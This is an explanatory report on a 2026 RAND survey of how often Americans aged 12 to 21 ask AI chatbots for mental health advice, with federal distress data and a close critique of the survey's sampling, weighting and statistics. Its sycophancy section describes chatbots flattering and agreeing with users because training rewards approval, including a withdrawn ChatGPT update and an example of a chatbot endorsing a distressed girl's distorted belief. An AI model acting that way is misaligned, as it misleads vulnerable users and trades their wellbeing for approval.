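# Young Americans' use of AI chatbots for mental health advice: the 2026 JAMA Pediatrics survey and the evidence around it

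## Young people's distress, the care they get and the chatbots they use

On June 1, 2026, the journal JAMA Pediatrics published a national survey by researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, and at several universities and hospitals. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had at some time asked an AI chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those users, 63.3% had told no one about it.

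Sadness and stress are ordinary feelings, so a young person who answered yes to the survey's question may not have had a disorder. But McBain and colleagues present their results in the context of serious illness, and the federal figures on that illness have changed since they wrote.

### Distress and untreated depression

The federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs the yearly National Survey on Drug Use and Health. The 2025 results, published eight weeks after the RAND paper, draw on answers from more than 60,000 people (SAMHSA, 2026). Among 12- to 17-year-olds, 15.1%, or 3.7 million, had had a major depressive episode in the past year. An episode lasts at least two weeks, during which a person feels depressed or loses interest in daily activities for most of the day, nearly every day, and also has problems such as trouble with sleep, eating, concentration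 or self-worth. SAMHSA identifies these episodes from teenagers' own answers, without an examination by a clinician. In the same age group, 18.0% had moderate or severe anxiety symptoms in the two weeks before they answered.

About one teenager in ten (10.3%, or 2.6 million) had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and 2.9%, or 738,000, had attempted it. The real figures may well be higher. Teenagers could also answer that they were unsure or did not want to say, and on the question about suicidal thoughts 13.8% did one or the other, which is more than said yes. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) warns of underestimates for this reason. It also has the five-year series, in percentages of 12- to 17-year-olds (its 2025 figure for suicidal thoughts differs from the press release by a tenth of a point):

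| Year | Major depressive episode | Serious thoughts of suicide | Suicide plan | Suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20.8 | 12.9 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 19.5 | 13.4 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 18.1 | 12.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 15.1 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The decline over the five years is statistically significant in all four columns. The Jed Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among young people, points out in *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* that the three suicide measures rose slightly between 2024 and 2025. These increases were half a percentage point or less and could be due to chance. But the foundation adds that suspected suicide attempts seen in emergency departments also fell from 2021 and then rose between 2024 and 2025 for this age group, so the rise deserves watching.

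The longer-term trend is worse. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveys high school students every two years. The share who felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 30% in 2013 to 42% in 2021, then fell to 40% in 2023, according to *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders* from KFF, a health policy research organization. CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) reports that the share fell again between 2023 and 2025 but remained above its 2015 level.

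The two federal surveys also report different rates of suicidal thinking. McBain and colleagues cite the CDC's finding that 20.4% of high school students had considered attempting suicide in 2023, while SAMHSA's figure for 12- to 17-year-olds that year is 12.3%. Part of the gap is due to age, since high school students are older on average than SAMHSA's group, and the option of declining to answer probably explains some of the rest. Differences in who answered and how researchers asked the question can produce gaps of this size between any surveys of teenagers, including those about chatbots.

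Chatbots like today's reached the public in late 2022 and spread among teenagers while measured depression was falling from a pandemic high, so worsening distress is a poor explanation for their uptake. A lack of care is a better candidate. According to SAMHSA, 57.7% of the 3.7 million teenagers with a major depressive episode in 2025 received some mental health treatment, which leaves about 1.6 million who received none.

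McBain and colleagues report nearly the same proportion, 4 in 10, from the 2023 survey, but this isn't evidence that access stayed the same. SAMHSA reworded its treatment questions in June 2024, and in its *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* it cautions against comparing the 2025 treatment figures with earlier ones. The survey also counts medication, a telehealth session or any counseling within the year as treatment, even if it wasn't enough, so the share without adequate care is probably larger than 42.3%.

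Many teenagers whose depression goes untreated don't feel that they are missing out on treatment. In the 2024 data, according to the National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Numbers Don’t Lie*, 1.5 million teenagers had a major depressive episode and received no treatment, and 42.4% of them perceived an unmet need for it. Some of the others may have talked to a friend or a chatbot and considered that sufficient, but the survey figures don't show whether they did.

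The RAND survey includes people up to age 21, and distress is also common among young adults. According to the Jed Foundation's summary of SAMHSA data, about 29% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had a mental illness in 2025, the highest rate of any adult age group, and about 11% had seriously thought about suicide.

### What the chatbots are

A chatbot is a program that replies to messages in a conversation. Older chatbots mostly chose from replies that a programmer had written. The chatbots discussed in this report run on large language models, which generate a new reply to each message.

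A developer builds such a model by training it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. Further training then trains the model to follow instructions and keep up a conversation. When a teenager sends a message, the model processes it along with the earlier messages and generates a reply piece by piece, selecting each piece from those it assigns a high probability. No person writes or reviews the reply before it appears. The same message can produce different replies on different days, and a fluent, kindly worded reply may still be wrong.

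Chatbots built on this technology serve different purposes. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, handles many kinds of requests, including questions about homework, computer code, recipes and breakups. A companion chatbot plays a character, friend or partner. Character.AI, for instance, offers many fictional characters, a large share of them created by users. A therapy chatbot provides psychological support or treatment, as does Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College developed and tested in a clinical trial. McBain and colleagues describe therapy chatbots as still nascent, as are the benchmarks for judging their performance.

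People do not always use these products as their categories suggest. A lonely 15-year-old can talk to ChatGPT every night as if to a friend, and can ask a Character.AI character for help with panic attacks. The distinction still matters, because a trial of a therapy chatbot is weak evidence of what happens when a teenager confides in a product that no clinician designed. The RAND questionnaire listed ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Meta AI as examples, which mixes general-purpose products with a companion service and includes no therapy chatbot. McBain and colleagues did not ask which one a respondent had used, so nobody can divide the 19.2% by type.

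### Sycophancy

Chatbots of every type can show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user. It comes partly from how developers train them.

After the first round of training, a developer commonly shows people two replies to the same message and asks which is better. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. The chatbot then produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot toward replies that score well. No one directly measures whether a reply helped its reader. The scores reflect approval, and people tend to approve of replies that take their side. If raters prefer agreement even slightly more often than its accuracy warrants, training will strengthen agreement along with the qualities the developer wanted.

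Ratings from the public can also make chatbots more sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after complaints that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Developers can counteract the tendency, for example by instructing raters to mark flattery down, so the degree of sycophancy varies between models.

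Sycophancy does little harm in most conversations, but it can do more to someone in distress, because low mood often comes with beliefs that need questioning. If a girl writes that all her friends secretly dislike her, a good counselor would take the feeling seriously and then ask what had happened that week. A sycophantic chatbot would accept the belief, sympathize, and perhaps help her draft a message ending the friendships. She may well feel understood and rate the exchange as helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that users in their own data who called a chatbot's advice helpful may have been responding to flattery rather than to the quality of the advice.

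### Why a distressed teenager might choose a chatbot

Young people took such troubles to the internet long before chatbots could hold a conversation. Studies from that period, which McBain and colleagues cite, found that adolescents often looked up mental health questions online, partly because it was cheap and easy and they did not have to give their names. A chatbot has the same advantages and also tailors its reply to the user. A web search for advice on sleeping before exams returns pages written for a general audience, and the reader has to work out which of them apply. With a chatbot, a student can explain that she has slept badly since her parents separated and has an exam on Thursday, and get a reply that takes both into account. If the suggestion doesn't help, she can say so and get another.

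The chatbot's advantages over a counselor are more practical. The basic versions of the popular chatbots are free and available at any hour. Seeing a counselor usually involves a wait and a bill, and if the patient is a minor, a parent often has to know.

Depressed teenagers' reasons for going without treatment fit this account fairly well. The Jed Foundation reports that among those who felt an unmet need in 2025, 87% thought they should be able to handle their mental health, emotions or behavior on their own. In addition, 63% worried about what people would think or say, 57% feared that their information would not stay private, and 54% did not think treatment would help. Teenagers who use a chatbot can feel that they are coping on their own, and nobody they know has to find out.

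Cost is not among those four leading reasons teenagers gave for going without treatment, but it ranks second, at 61.4%, in the SAMHSA list that isn't limited to teenagers. Secrecy may therefore matter more than price to a 14-year-old, who rarely pays the bill. This is an inference, because SAMHSA's list does not show what teenagers turned to instead of treatment.

Privacy also has a narrow meaning here. The conversation is hidden from parents and classmates, but the company that runs the chatbot will usually have a copy. The seclusion makes it easy to confide, but these exchanges take place without oversight by adults or mental health professionals, as McBain and colleagues point out, so no one is there to notice bad advice.

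### Four statistical terms

The RAND study is a cross-sectional survey, meaning the researchers questioned each person once, all at about the same time. Such a survey can show that two things, such as low mood and chatbot use, tend to occur together, but it provides little evidence of whether one led to the other.

The survey's results are weighted percentages, in which some answers count for more than others so that the sample matches the population. If 18-year-olds make up 5% of the respondents but 10% of the population, each of their answers counts double. Weighting can correct only for traits the researchers have measured, such as age and region, so the results could still be skewed if, for instance, people who like chatbots were more willing to answer.

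A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a percentage from a simple random sample, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the result, where p is the result as a fraction and n is the number of respondents. If the result is 20% from 1,000 people, the interval runs from about 17.5% to 22.5%. Weighting generally widens the interval. The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples, so a misleading question can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

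An adjusted odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, with other measured traits held constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a third of one group and a fifth of another have used a chatbot, their odds are 0.5 and 0.25, so the unadjusted odds ratio is 2, but the first group's percentage is only about 1.7 times the second's. Reading an odds ratio of 2 as "twice as likely" therefore exaggerates the difference, and does so more when the outcome is more common.

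## How the RAND survey was carried out

The 19.2% figure comes from the answers of 1,009 people who already belonged to the American Youth Panel, a standing group of young people who answer online surveys on many subjects. RAND launched the panel in 2024 with sponsorship from the Gates Foundation and now puts its size at roughly 2,000 people aged 12 to 21. The National Institute of Mental Health, a federal research agency, supported the chatbot study, according to RAND's press release, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

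### From a postal address to the panel

RAND recruits panel members by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses, so researchers know each listed household's chance of receiving one. They would not know this if they posted a link online and let anyone answer.

*Students Lose Interest in Math* (Schwartz, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) describes the first recruitment drive, in 2024. The researchers started from the Postal Service's list of addresses, to which a marketing company had added information from public records, consumer surveys and other sources. Writing to every kind of household would have cost too much, so they kept only homes where at least two sources indicated a resident of the right age. They then drew 65,000 of these homes at random: 13,000 each from California, Florida, New York and Texas, which particularly interested the Gates Foundation, and 13,000 from the rest of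 the country.

Each home received a letter inviting one adult to join, with a $2 bill showing through a window in the envelope. Adults from 7.7% of the homes joined, 5,014 in all. Of these, 463 were aged 18 to 21 and went straight into the youth panel, and another 1,382 were older adults with a child aged 12 to 17 at home. RAND also approached parents in its existing adult panel, the American Life Panel, where it had identified 346 members with a child of that age. Pollard and Baird reported in *The RAND American Life Panel* (2017) that some of the panel's members at one time had joined through referrals and other nonrandom routes. Schwartz and colleagues, describing its more recent membership, list only people RAND recruited through randomly dialed phone numbers or postal addresses.

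Children could join only with a parent's permission. Some parents let RAND send surveys directly to the child, while others chose to read a description of each survey first and decide each time. The child then had to agree too, which researchers call assent because minors generally cannot give legal consent. RAND invited 1,026 children whose parents had approved, and 631 joined.

Schwartz and colleagues planned to recruit another 1,000 young people in spring 2025, so these figures describe only part of the panel that existed by November. The heavy sampling of four states seems to have mattered little by then. The Midwest contains none of the four, but it accounted for 22.8% of respondents in the RAND survey before weighting and 21.0% after.

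### Who answered

In November 2025, McBain and colleagues invited 1,727 panel members to take an online survey in English. RAND sends survey invitations to its panel members by email and text message, and they can answer on a phone. According to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* for panel members, members earn $10 to $20 for each completed survey, depending on its length, and can skip questions without losing the payment. RAND keeps the answers confidential and holds a federal certificate that allows it to refuse to identify a respondent, even under a subpoena.

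Those protections should make it easier to admit to something private, but they may not fully reassure a 13-year-old whose mother has just read a description of the survey and approved it. Some young people who use chatbots secretly may have answered no for that reason, which would make the 19.2% figure too low.

Of the 1,727 people invited, 1,009 (58.4%) responded. This rate covers only people who had already joined the panel, so it does not count households that threw away RAND's letter, parents who declined to enroll a child or children who declined to join.

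The first recruitment drive, in which 7.7% of homes joined, shows roughly how much difference this makes. Multiplying that share by the 58.4% of panel members who responded gives 4.5%. For minors, only 61.5% of the invited children joined, which lowers the figure to 2.8%, without counting parents who refused. Some of the 65,000 homes must have had nobody of the right age, so the rate among eligible families was higher, though still far below 58.4%.

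A low response rate biases a result only if the people who are missing use chatbots differently from those who answered, and there are reasons to expect differences in both directions. People who join an online panel and fill in surveys on their phones are probably more comfortable with technology than average, which would push the estimate up. But a depressed teenager may ignore the invitation, and a parent may want to shield a troubled child from questions about feelings. The panel also excludes young people living in institutions. If young people in distress use chatbots for advice more than others do, their absence would pull the estimate down.

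These effects could be larger than the survey's chance error. Suppose that 10% of the 718 invited panel members who did not respond were users. The rate among everyone invited would then be 15.4%. If 30% were users, it would be 23.7%. The 10% and 30% figures are hypothetical but plausible.

McBain and colleagues weighted the answers by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and region to correct some of the sample's imbalance. Weighting reduced the share of White non-Hispanic respondents from 64.1% to 49.8% and the share of female respondents from 56.5% to 48.8%. The researchers did not weight by family income, parents' education, time spent online or mental health, so the sample could still differ from young Americans as a whole in those traits.

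### The six questions

Respondents first saw the list of example chatbots, from ChatGPT to Meta AI. The list would have helped a 12-year-old who chats with My AI on Snapchat, but doesn't think of it as artificial intelligence, to recognize that it counted. But someone who used only an unlisted companion chatbot had to work that out on their own.

McBain and colleagues then asked respondents whether they had ever used an AI chatbot. They asked only those who said yes whether they had ever sought mental health advice from one. The 19.2% is a share of all respondents, including those who had never used a chatbot.

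The word "ever" makes this measure broad enough to count as users both a 20-year-old who asked ChatGPT about a breakup only once, in 2023, and someone who confides in a chatbot every night. The third question, on frequency, partly separates them. Users could choose "hardly ever", "at least once a month", "at least once a week" or "daily or almost daily". None of these fits a person who first asked a chatbot for advice last week, or one who relied on a chatbot for a few bad months and then stopped.

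On the fourth question, users rated the advice as very helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Two of the three choices are favorable, and none lets users report that the advice did harm. Someone who got good advice once and bad advice another time would probably pick "somewhat helpful", which McBain and colleagues combine with "very helpful" in their main figure.

The fifth question was whether the user had told anyone, such as a parent, a sibling or a friend. Users could evidently name more than one kind of person, because the published shares add up to more than 100%. The answers come only from the young people, and McBain and colleagues don't compare them with what parents know. RAND could make that comparison, since about 900 members of its separate parents panel have a child aged 12 to 17 in the youth panel.

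Finally, McBain and colleagues asked all respondents, including those who had never used a chatbot, whether they had spoken to a clinician about their mental health in the past six months. They write "clinician" when describing the question but "physician" when reporting the answers. A teenager who sees a psychologist or school counselor might answer yes to a question about clinicians and no to one about physicians. The clinician question covered six months and the chatbot question covered a lifetime, so the answers can't show which came first.

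### What counts as mental health advice

The wording of the second question matters most, and McBain and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their methods section, they describe it as asking about mental health advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. When discussing limitations, they quote the wording as "advice or help when you feel sad, angry, or nervous", without "stressed".

Respondents more likely saw the version with "stressed", because it also appears in the press release. The shorter version closely matches the question in an earlier RAND survey and may have been carried over from there. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) conducted that survey in February and March 2025 and reported it in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*. The extra word could matter a good deal, because many students who would not call themselves sad, angry or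 nervous would readily say they are stressed.

A 16-year-old who can't sleep before a chemistry exam and asks ChatGPT how to calm down would count as a user, because she asked for help when nervous. So would a classmate who has been thinking about suicide and asks Gemini whether the thoughts will ever stop. Both would count equally toward the 19.2%, and the later questions would not distinguish them if both had asked once, found the reply somewhat helpful and told nobody.

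Suppose the first student, still nervous, asks ChatGPT to explain the chemistry. Taken literally, "advice or help when you feel nervous" covers this too. She would be less likely to say yes if the question mentioned mental health, as the description in the methods section does. So some of the yes answers may come from stressed students who wanted help with schoolwork, though probably not many.

The question could also miss people whom a psychologist would want to count, such as a lonely boy who talks to a Character.AI character every evening but never asks for advice, or a young woman with obsessive thoughts who does not recognize her state in any of the four feelings. It would also exclude someone who feels fine but asks about a friend's panic attacks, although the reply might affect how the friend gets help.

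McBain and colleagues chose everyday words so that a 12-year-old would understand them. A question about depression or anxiety disorders would have missed children who have the symptoms but don't know the terms.

### How precise the estimate is

McBain and colleagues print no confidence interval beside the 19.2%, but it is easy to approximate. For a simple random sample of 1,009 people, the margin of error is

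1.96 × √(0.192 × 0.808 / 1,009) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points either way. The interval would run from 16.8% to 21.6%.

Weighting makes the real margin of error wider because it makes the result depend more on some respondents than on others. The design effect is the factor by which a survey's design and weighting multiply the variance of an estimate, and the margin of error is multiplied by its square root. If the design effect were 2, which is an assumption and not a published figure, the margin would be about 3.4 points and the interval roughly 15.8% to 22.6%.

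Other figures suggest that a design effect of 2 is somewhat cautious. Schwartz and colleagues report 1.26 for the youth panel's first full survey, which had 724 respondents. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for 1,458 teenagers. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of at most 2.6 points, so the implied design effect is about 1.65. McBain and colleagues' confidence intervals for the odds ratios on sex and on seeing a physician are also about as wide as a design effect of 1.6 or 1.7 would produce. With a design effect of 1.65, the margin around the 19.2% is 3.1 points.

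The results for users alone, which cover how often they seek advice, whether they find it helpful and whether they tell anyone, are much less precise because they come from only 184 people. For the 63.3% who had told no one, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for a simple random sample and 10 if weighting doubles the variance. With the larger margin, the true share could be anywhere from about 53% to 73%.

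### The authors' limitations and the age weights

McBain and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was modest and that nonresponse may have biased the results. People who answer a web survey in English may also be more or less likely than others to use chatbots. The survey did not ask about diagnoses or which chatbots people used. The researchers did not examine how experiences and outcomes differed between respondents or assess the quality of the advice. They call their results a snapshot of late 2025 because chatbots keep changing.

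They do not mention a problem with the age weights. The survey covers ten years of age, and roughly equal numbers of Americans are at each age. Those aged 12 to 14 should therefore make up about 30% of the weighted sample, but they make up only 20.0%:

| Age group | Expected share, if each year of age is equal | Share of respondents | Share after weighting | Users among respondents, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
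| 12–14 | 30% | 23.0% | 20.0% | 23 of 229 (10.0%) |
| 15–17 | 30% | 45.1% | 39.6% | 83 of 448 (18.5%) |
| 18–21 | 40% | 31.9% | 40.4% | 78 of 315 (24.8%) |

The last column covers 992 people, because the detailed analysis leaves out 17 respondents.

Children aged 12 to 14 were underrepresented among the respondents, and weighting reduced their share further, probably because the researchers weighted everyone aged 12 to 17 as a single group. That group makes up 59.6% of the weighted sample, close to the 60% expected if each of the ten years of age surveyed were equally represented. But weighting reduced the shares of ages 12 to 14 and 15 to 17 by nearly the same proportion, about 13% and 12% respectively, so the imbalance between them remained.

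Other panels have trouble reaching the youngest teenagers too. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, runs a panel for ages 13 to 17. In NORC's *AmeriSpeak Teen Panel Overview*, 13-year-olds make up 20% of the population in that age range but 4% of the teenagers interviewed, before weighting.

The imbalance in the RAND survey pushes the estimate up, because the youngest group uses chatbots for advice the least. The size of the effect can be estimated by combining the unweighted rates in the table with the expected age shares:

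0.30 × 10.0% + 0.30 × 18.5% + 0.40 × 24.8% ≈ 18.5%.

The same calculation with the published age shares gives 19.3%, close to the paper's 19.2%, so the shortcut seems to work well enough. The correction lowers the estimate by somewhat less than one percentage point, which reduces the estimated number of users from 8.2 million to about 7.9 million.

That is well within the margin of error, and "nearly 1 in 5" remains a fair description. But a larger sample weighted the same way would not remove this error. The error also makes it harder to compare the results with the earlier RAND survey, in which 12- to 14-year-olds made up 30.0% of the weighted sample.

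## What the survey found

If the 19.2% estimate is right, about 8.2 million Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice at least once by November 2025. The share was 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21 and 25.0% among girls and young women.

The survey's figure of nearly 20% counts young people who have used AI for mental health advice at least once, and more than half of them hardly ever do so. Accounts of the survey tend to omit "at least once". Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, quotes Hao Yu, who led the study, as saying that nearly 20% of young people "are using AI for mental health advice", and the title of RAND's press release also uses the present tense.

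### How often users ask

McBain and colleagues report that 42.8% of users sought advice at least monthly. The table below converts the answers into shares of all Americans aged 12 to 21. Its figure for "hardly ever" is the remainder.

| How often | Share of users | Share of all aged 12–21 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever | 57.2% | 11.0% | 4.7 million |
| At least once a month | 26.3% | 5.0% | 2.2 million |
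| At least once a week | 10.8% | 2.1% | 890,000 |
| Daily or almost daily | 5.8% | 1.1% | 480,000 |

About 1 in 12 young Americans, or 3.5 million people, therefore use chatbots for mental health advice at least monthly. With a design effect of 1.65, the true share could be from about 1 in 17 to 1 in 10. The daily figure is much less certain, because 5.8% of the 184 users in the sample is only about 11 people.

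### How helpful they found the advice

Most users (91.7%) found the advice helpful, but only 25.0% called it very helpful, while 66.7% called it somewhat helpful. The other 8.3% called it not helpful. Since 57.2% of users hardly ever asked for advice, at least 48.9% must have found it helpful but hardly ever asked for it. They may have needed advice only occasionally, or thought it was fine but not worth seeking regularly.

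The ratings measure how much users liked the advice, not how good it was, and McBain and colleagues warn that sycophancy may have raised them. Yu told Powell that one advantage of chatbots is that they are nice and rarely harsh, which could lead users to rate even unsound advice favorably. Respondents did not rate advice from a friend, a mother or a school counselor, so the survey offers no comparison. If 95% of young people would call their friends' advice at least somewhat helpful, the chatbots' 91.7% would be ordinary. Judging quality requires reading the replies, as researchers have done in tests with simulated teenagers.

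Still, users' opinions deserve some weight. A student who asked how to fall asleep before an exam knows better than an outside reviewer whether the suggestion worked. Researchers already rely on teenagers' own answers to measure depression. Feeling calmer or less alone for an evening is also a benefit, even if a clinician would have advised something else.

But users are poor judges of advice when the harm comes later or when their illness affects their judgment. For instance, a girl whose chatbot wrongly agrees that her friends dislike her may not discover for months how the advice harmed her. The 91.7% includes cases like hers and the student's, in unknown proportions.

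The 8.3% who were dissatisfied amount to about 15 people, too few to tell which kinds of users were more likely to find the advice unhelpful. All 16 Black users gave the same answer, presumably that the advice was helpful, so the researchers could not calculate an odds ratio for them. Users who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had lower odds of calling the advice helpful (adjusted odds ratio 0.40). These users may have had professional advice to compare with the chatbot's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 1.29, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

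### Who the users were

To compare groups, McBain and colleagues used logistic regression, a method that breaks down the logarithm of the odds of being a user into a sum with one term for each trait:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × female + b₂ × aged 15–17 + b₃ × aged 18–21 + …

Here p is the probability that a respondent is a user, and "female" equals 1 for female respondents and 0 for male ones. The computer finds the values of a and the b's that best fit the weighted answers. Raising e to the power b₁ gives the adjusted odds ratio for females compared with males, which was 2.10 (confidence interval 1.36 to 3.23).

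The published percentages give a rough unadjusted odds ratio of 2 for females compared with males. The sample represents 20.9 million females, of whom 25.0%, or 5.2 million, are users. That leaves about 3.0 million users among 21.4 million males, or roughly 14%. The odds of use are therefore 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33 for females and 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.16 for males. Adjustment hardly changed the ratio, so differences in age, race or region explain little of the gap between the sexes.

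AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), a news report for health professionals, describes girls and young women as "twice as likely" to report use, though by the percentages they were about 1.8 times as likely. It exaggerates the age difference more, presenting an odds ratio of 3.65 as "nearly 4 times as likely". The share of users was only about 2.5 times as high among respondents aged 18 to 21 as among those aged 12 to 14.

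The main comparisons are as follows, with unweighted counts:

| Group | Users in the group | Comparison group | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 127 of 569 (22.3%) | Male: 57 of 423 (13.5%) | 2.10 (1.36–3.23) |
| Aged 15–17 | 83 of 448 (18.5%) | Aged 12–14: 23 of 229 (10.0%) | 2.84 (1.53–5.28) |
| Aged 18–21 | 78 of 315 (24.8%) | Aged 12–14: 23 of 229 (10.0%) | 3.65 (1.98–6.74) |
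| Black | 16 of 94 (17.0%) | White: 113 of 641 (17.6%) | 0.79 (0.40–1.55) |
| Hispanic | 38 of 189 (20.1%) | White: 113 of 641 (17.6%) | 1.27 (0.75–2.15) |
| Other race or ethnicity | 17 of 68 (25.0%) | White: 113 of 641 (17.6%) | 2.50 (1.22–5.13) |
| Metropolitan area | 162 of 860 (18.8%) | Elsewhere: 22 of 132 (16.7%) | 1.09 (0.57–2.08) |
| Talked to a physician about mental health | 54 of 224 (24.1%) | Did not: 130 of 768 (16.9%) | 1.89 (1.18–3.03) |

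McBain and colleagues suggest that females use chatbots more because they have more mental health conditions. Federal data in KFF's *Recent Trends in Mental Health and Substance Use Concerns Among Adolescents* fit this explanation. In 2021 and 2022, 31% of girls aged 12 to 17 had recent symptoms of anxiety, compared with 12% of boys, and 25% had symptoms of depression, compared with 10% of boys. The gap in distress is wider than the gap in chatbot use, so distressed boys may be as willing as distressed girls to ask a chatbot. The RAND survey didn't measure distress, so it can't show whether they are.

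Because use rises with age, about half of all users are legal adults. The 24.1% rate at ages 18 to 21 represents 4.2 million people, which leaves 4.0 million users among minors, or 15.8% of those aged 12 to 17. Weighting the youngest children properly lowers the rate for minors to about 14%. McBain and colleagues suggest that older respondents have greater mental health needs, easier access to smartphones and less parental supervision. Older respondents have also had more years to try a chatbot, and a single use is enough to be counted as a user.

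The findings on race are weaker. The "other" category combines everyone who was not Black, Hispanic or non-Hispanic White, so its higher rate can't be attributed to any one group. Black respondents were about as likely as White respondents to have asked a chatbot for advice, but among users they had higher odds of asking at least monthly (adjusted odds ratio 5.45). McBain and colleagues describe this as "over 5 times more likely", again treating odds as probabilities. If a hypothetical 35% of White users asked at least monthly, an odds ratio of 5.45 would mean that about 75% of Black users did, roughly twice the share.

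The sample included only 16 Black users, so the confidence interval for that ratio is wide (1.44 to 20.66), and McBain and colleagues call for further study. They suggest that Black youth may have less access to professionals or find them less responsive. Access is indeed unequal. In a federal survey reported by the news service HealthDay (2025), 31.7% of White adolescents had a mental health visit, a significantly higher share than among minority adolescents. But if poor access were driving Black youth to chatbots, more of them should have tried one, and the JAMA Pediatrics survey doesn't show that.

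Some of the differences could also be due to chance. McBain and colleagues report 43 odds ratios across their four outcomes. About two would be expected to reach statistical significance even with no real differences, and six did. Those for sex and age are the most secure, with P values of 0.001 or lower, while both racial differences have P values of 0.01. The racial patterns also differ between the two RAND surveys.

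### Users with and without professional care

Of all respondents, 21.1% had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, and 27.7% of this group had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. These percentages imply that about 2.5 million young Americans had done both. AJMC concludes that chatbots can work alongside formal care, not only in its place, and this is true of some people.

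Subtracting those 2.5 million leaves 5.7 million users, about 70% of the total, who had not talked to a physician. Young people who had talked to a physician were more likely to be users, but the group who had not was much larger, at 33.8 million people, of whom about 17% were users.

Neither fact shows whether chatbots supplement care or replace it. Distressed people are more likely to seek both care and chatbot advice, so the two would be linked even if care made people less likely to use a chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of distressed young people in care use chatbots for advice, compared with 35% of those not in care. Among young people who are not distressed, the shares are 10% and 12%. If 80% of those in care are distressed but only 20% of those not in care, overall use is 26% in care and 17% without it. These rates are close to the survey's, although care lowers chatbot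 use at both levels of distress in this example.

The 70% figure is also weaker evidence that chatbots are replacing professional care than it may seem. Many of these users probably asked about ordinary stress that didn't need a professional, and nobody knows how many would have sought one if chatbots didn't exist. Others may have seen a counselor and not counted the visits, or had treatment that ended seven months earlier.

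The wording of the question probably matters a great deal. CDC's *Data and Statistics on Children's Mental Health* reports that 55% of 12- to 17-year-olds had discussed their mental or emotional health with a health care professional in the past year, more than twice the RAND survey's 21.1%. The CDC figure covers a longer period and a younger group, and its wording could include a pediatrician's routine questions at a checkup. If RAND had asked the CDC's question, the share of users who appeared to have no contact with professionals might have been far below 70%.

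In the survey, 16.7% of young people outside metropolitan areas used chatbots for mental health advice, compared with 18.8% of those in metropolitan areas. Yu told Powell that chatbots have particular advantages for people in rural and remote areas where clinicians are scarce. If that scarcity were a major cause of use, use should be higher outside metropolitan areas. Only 132 respondents lived outside metropolitan areas, so there could still be a moderate difference in either direction.

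Some adolescents could be using chatbots in place of therapy. KFF reports that 20% of adolescents went without therapy they needed because of cost, fear of what others would think or not knowing how to get help. To find out how many of them turned to a chatbot instead, a survey would have to ask the same people about their distress, the care they had sought and what they would have done without a chatbot.

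### The comparison with counseling

McBain and colleagues write that the share who had used a chatbot for advice (19.2%) is similar to the share who receive counseling from a mental health professional (19.8%). They caution that the two measures are not equivalent, because counseling is formal clinical care and their question about chatbots covers a broader range of contacts. The figures also cover different ages and lengths of time.

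The paper attributes the 19.8% to *Bullying Victimization Among Teenagers* (Haile, Arockiaraj and colleagues, 2024), a federal brief that contains no figure on counseling. But the brief draws on the National Health Interview Survey–Teen, which does ask about it. CDC's page on children's mental health uses the same survey and reports that 20% of 12- to 17-year-olds received mental health therapy in the past 12 months, which is almost certainly the 19.8% rounded. The page also has the 18% for depression and 20% for anxiety that the RAND paper attributes to the bullying brief. Both are shares of teenagers with recent symptoms, though the paper calls the second "anxiety disorders". The page's figures come from CDC's online tool, *Interactive Summary Health Statistics for Teens*, which opens on a table about bullying. This may explain the mistaken reference.

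The federal survey ran from July 2021 to December 2023, so it began more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Interviewers first questioned a parent, who then decided whether to let the teenager take a 15-minute online survey. Haile and colleagues report that parents gave permission for 60.4% of the teenagers and that 46.2% of those teenagers took part, for an overall response rate of 27.9%.

Teenagers may also underreport their care. *Comparison of Parent and Teen Reports of Teen Healthcare Use* (Ng, Bottoms-McClain and colleagues, 2025) matched the answers of 1,955 teenagers with those of their parents. In the past year, 83.0% of the teenagers reported a doctor's visit, while 91.4% of the parents reported one for their child. The study did not compare answers about therapy, but a similar gap there would put the true counseling figure above 20%.

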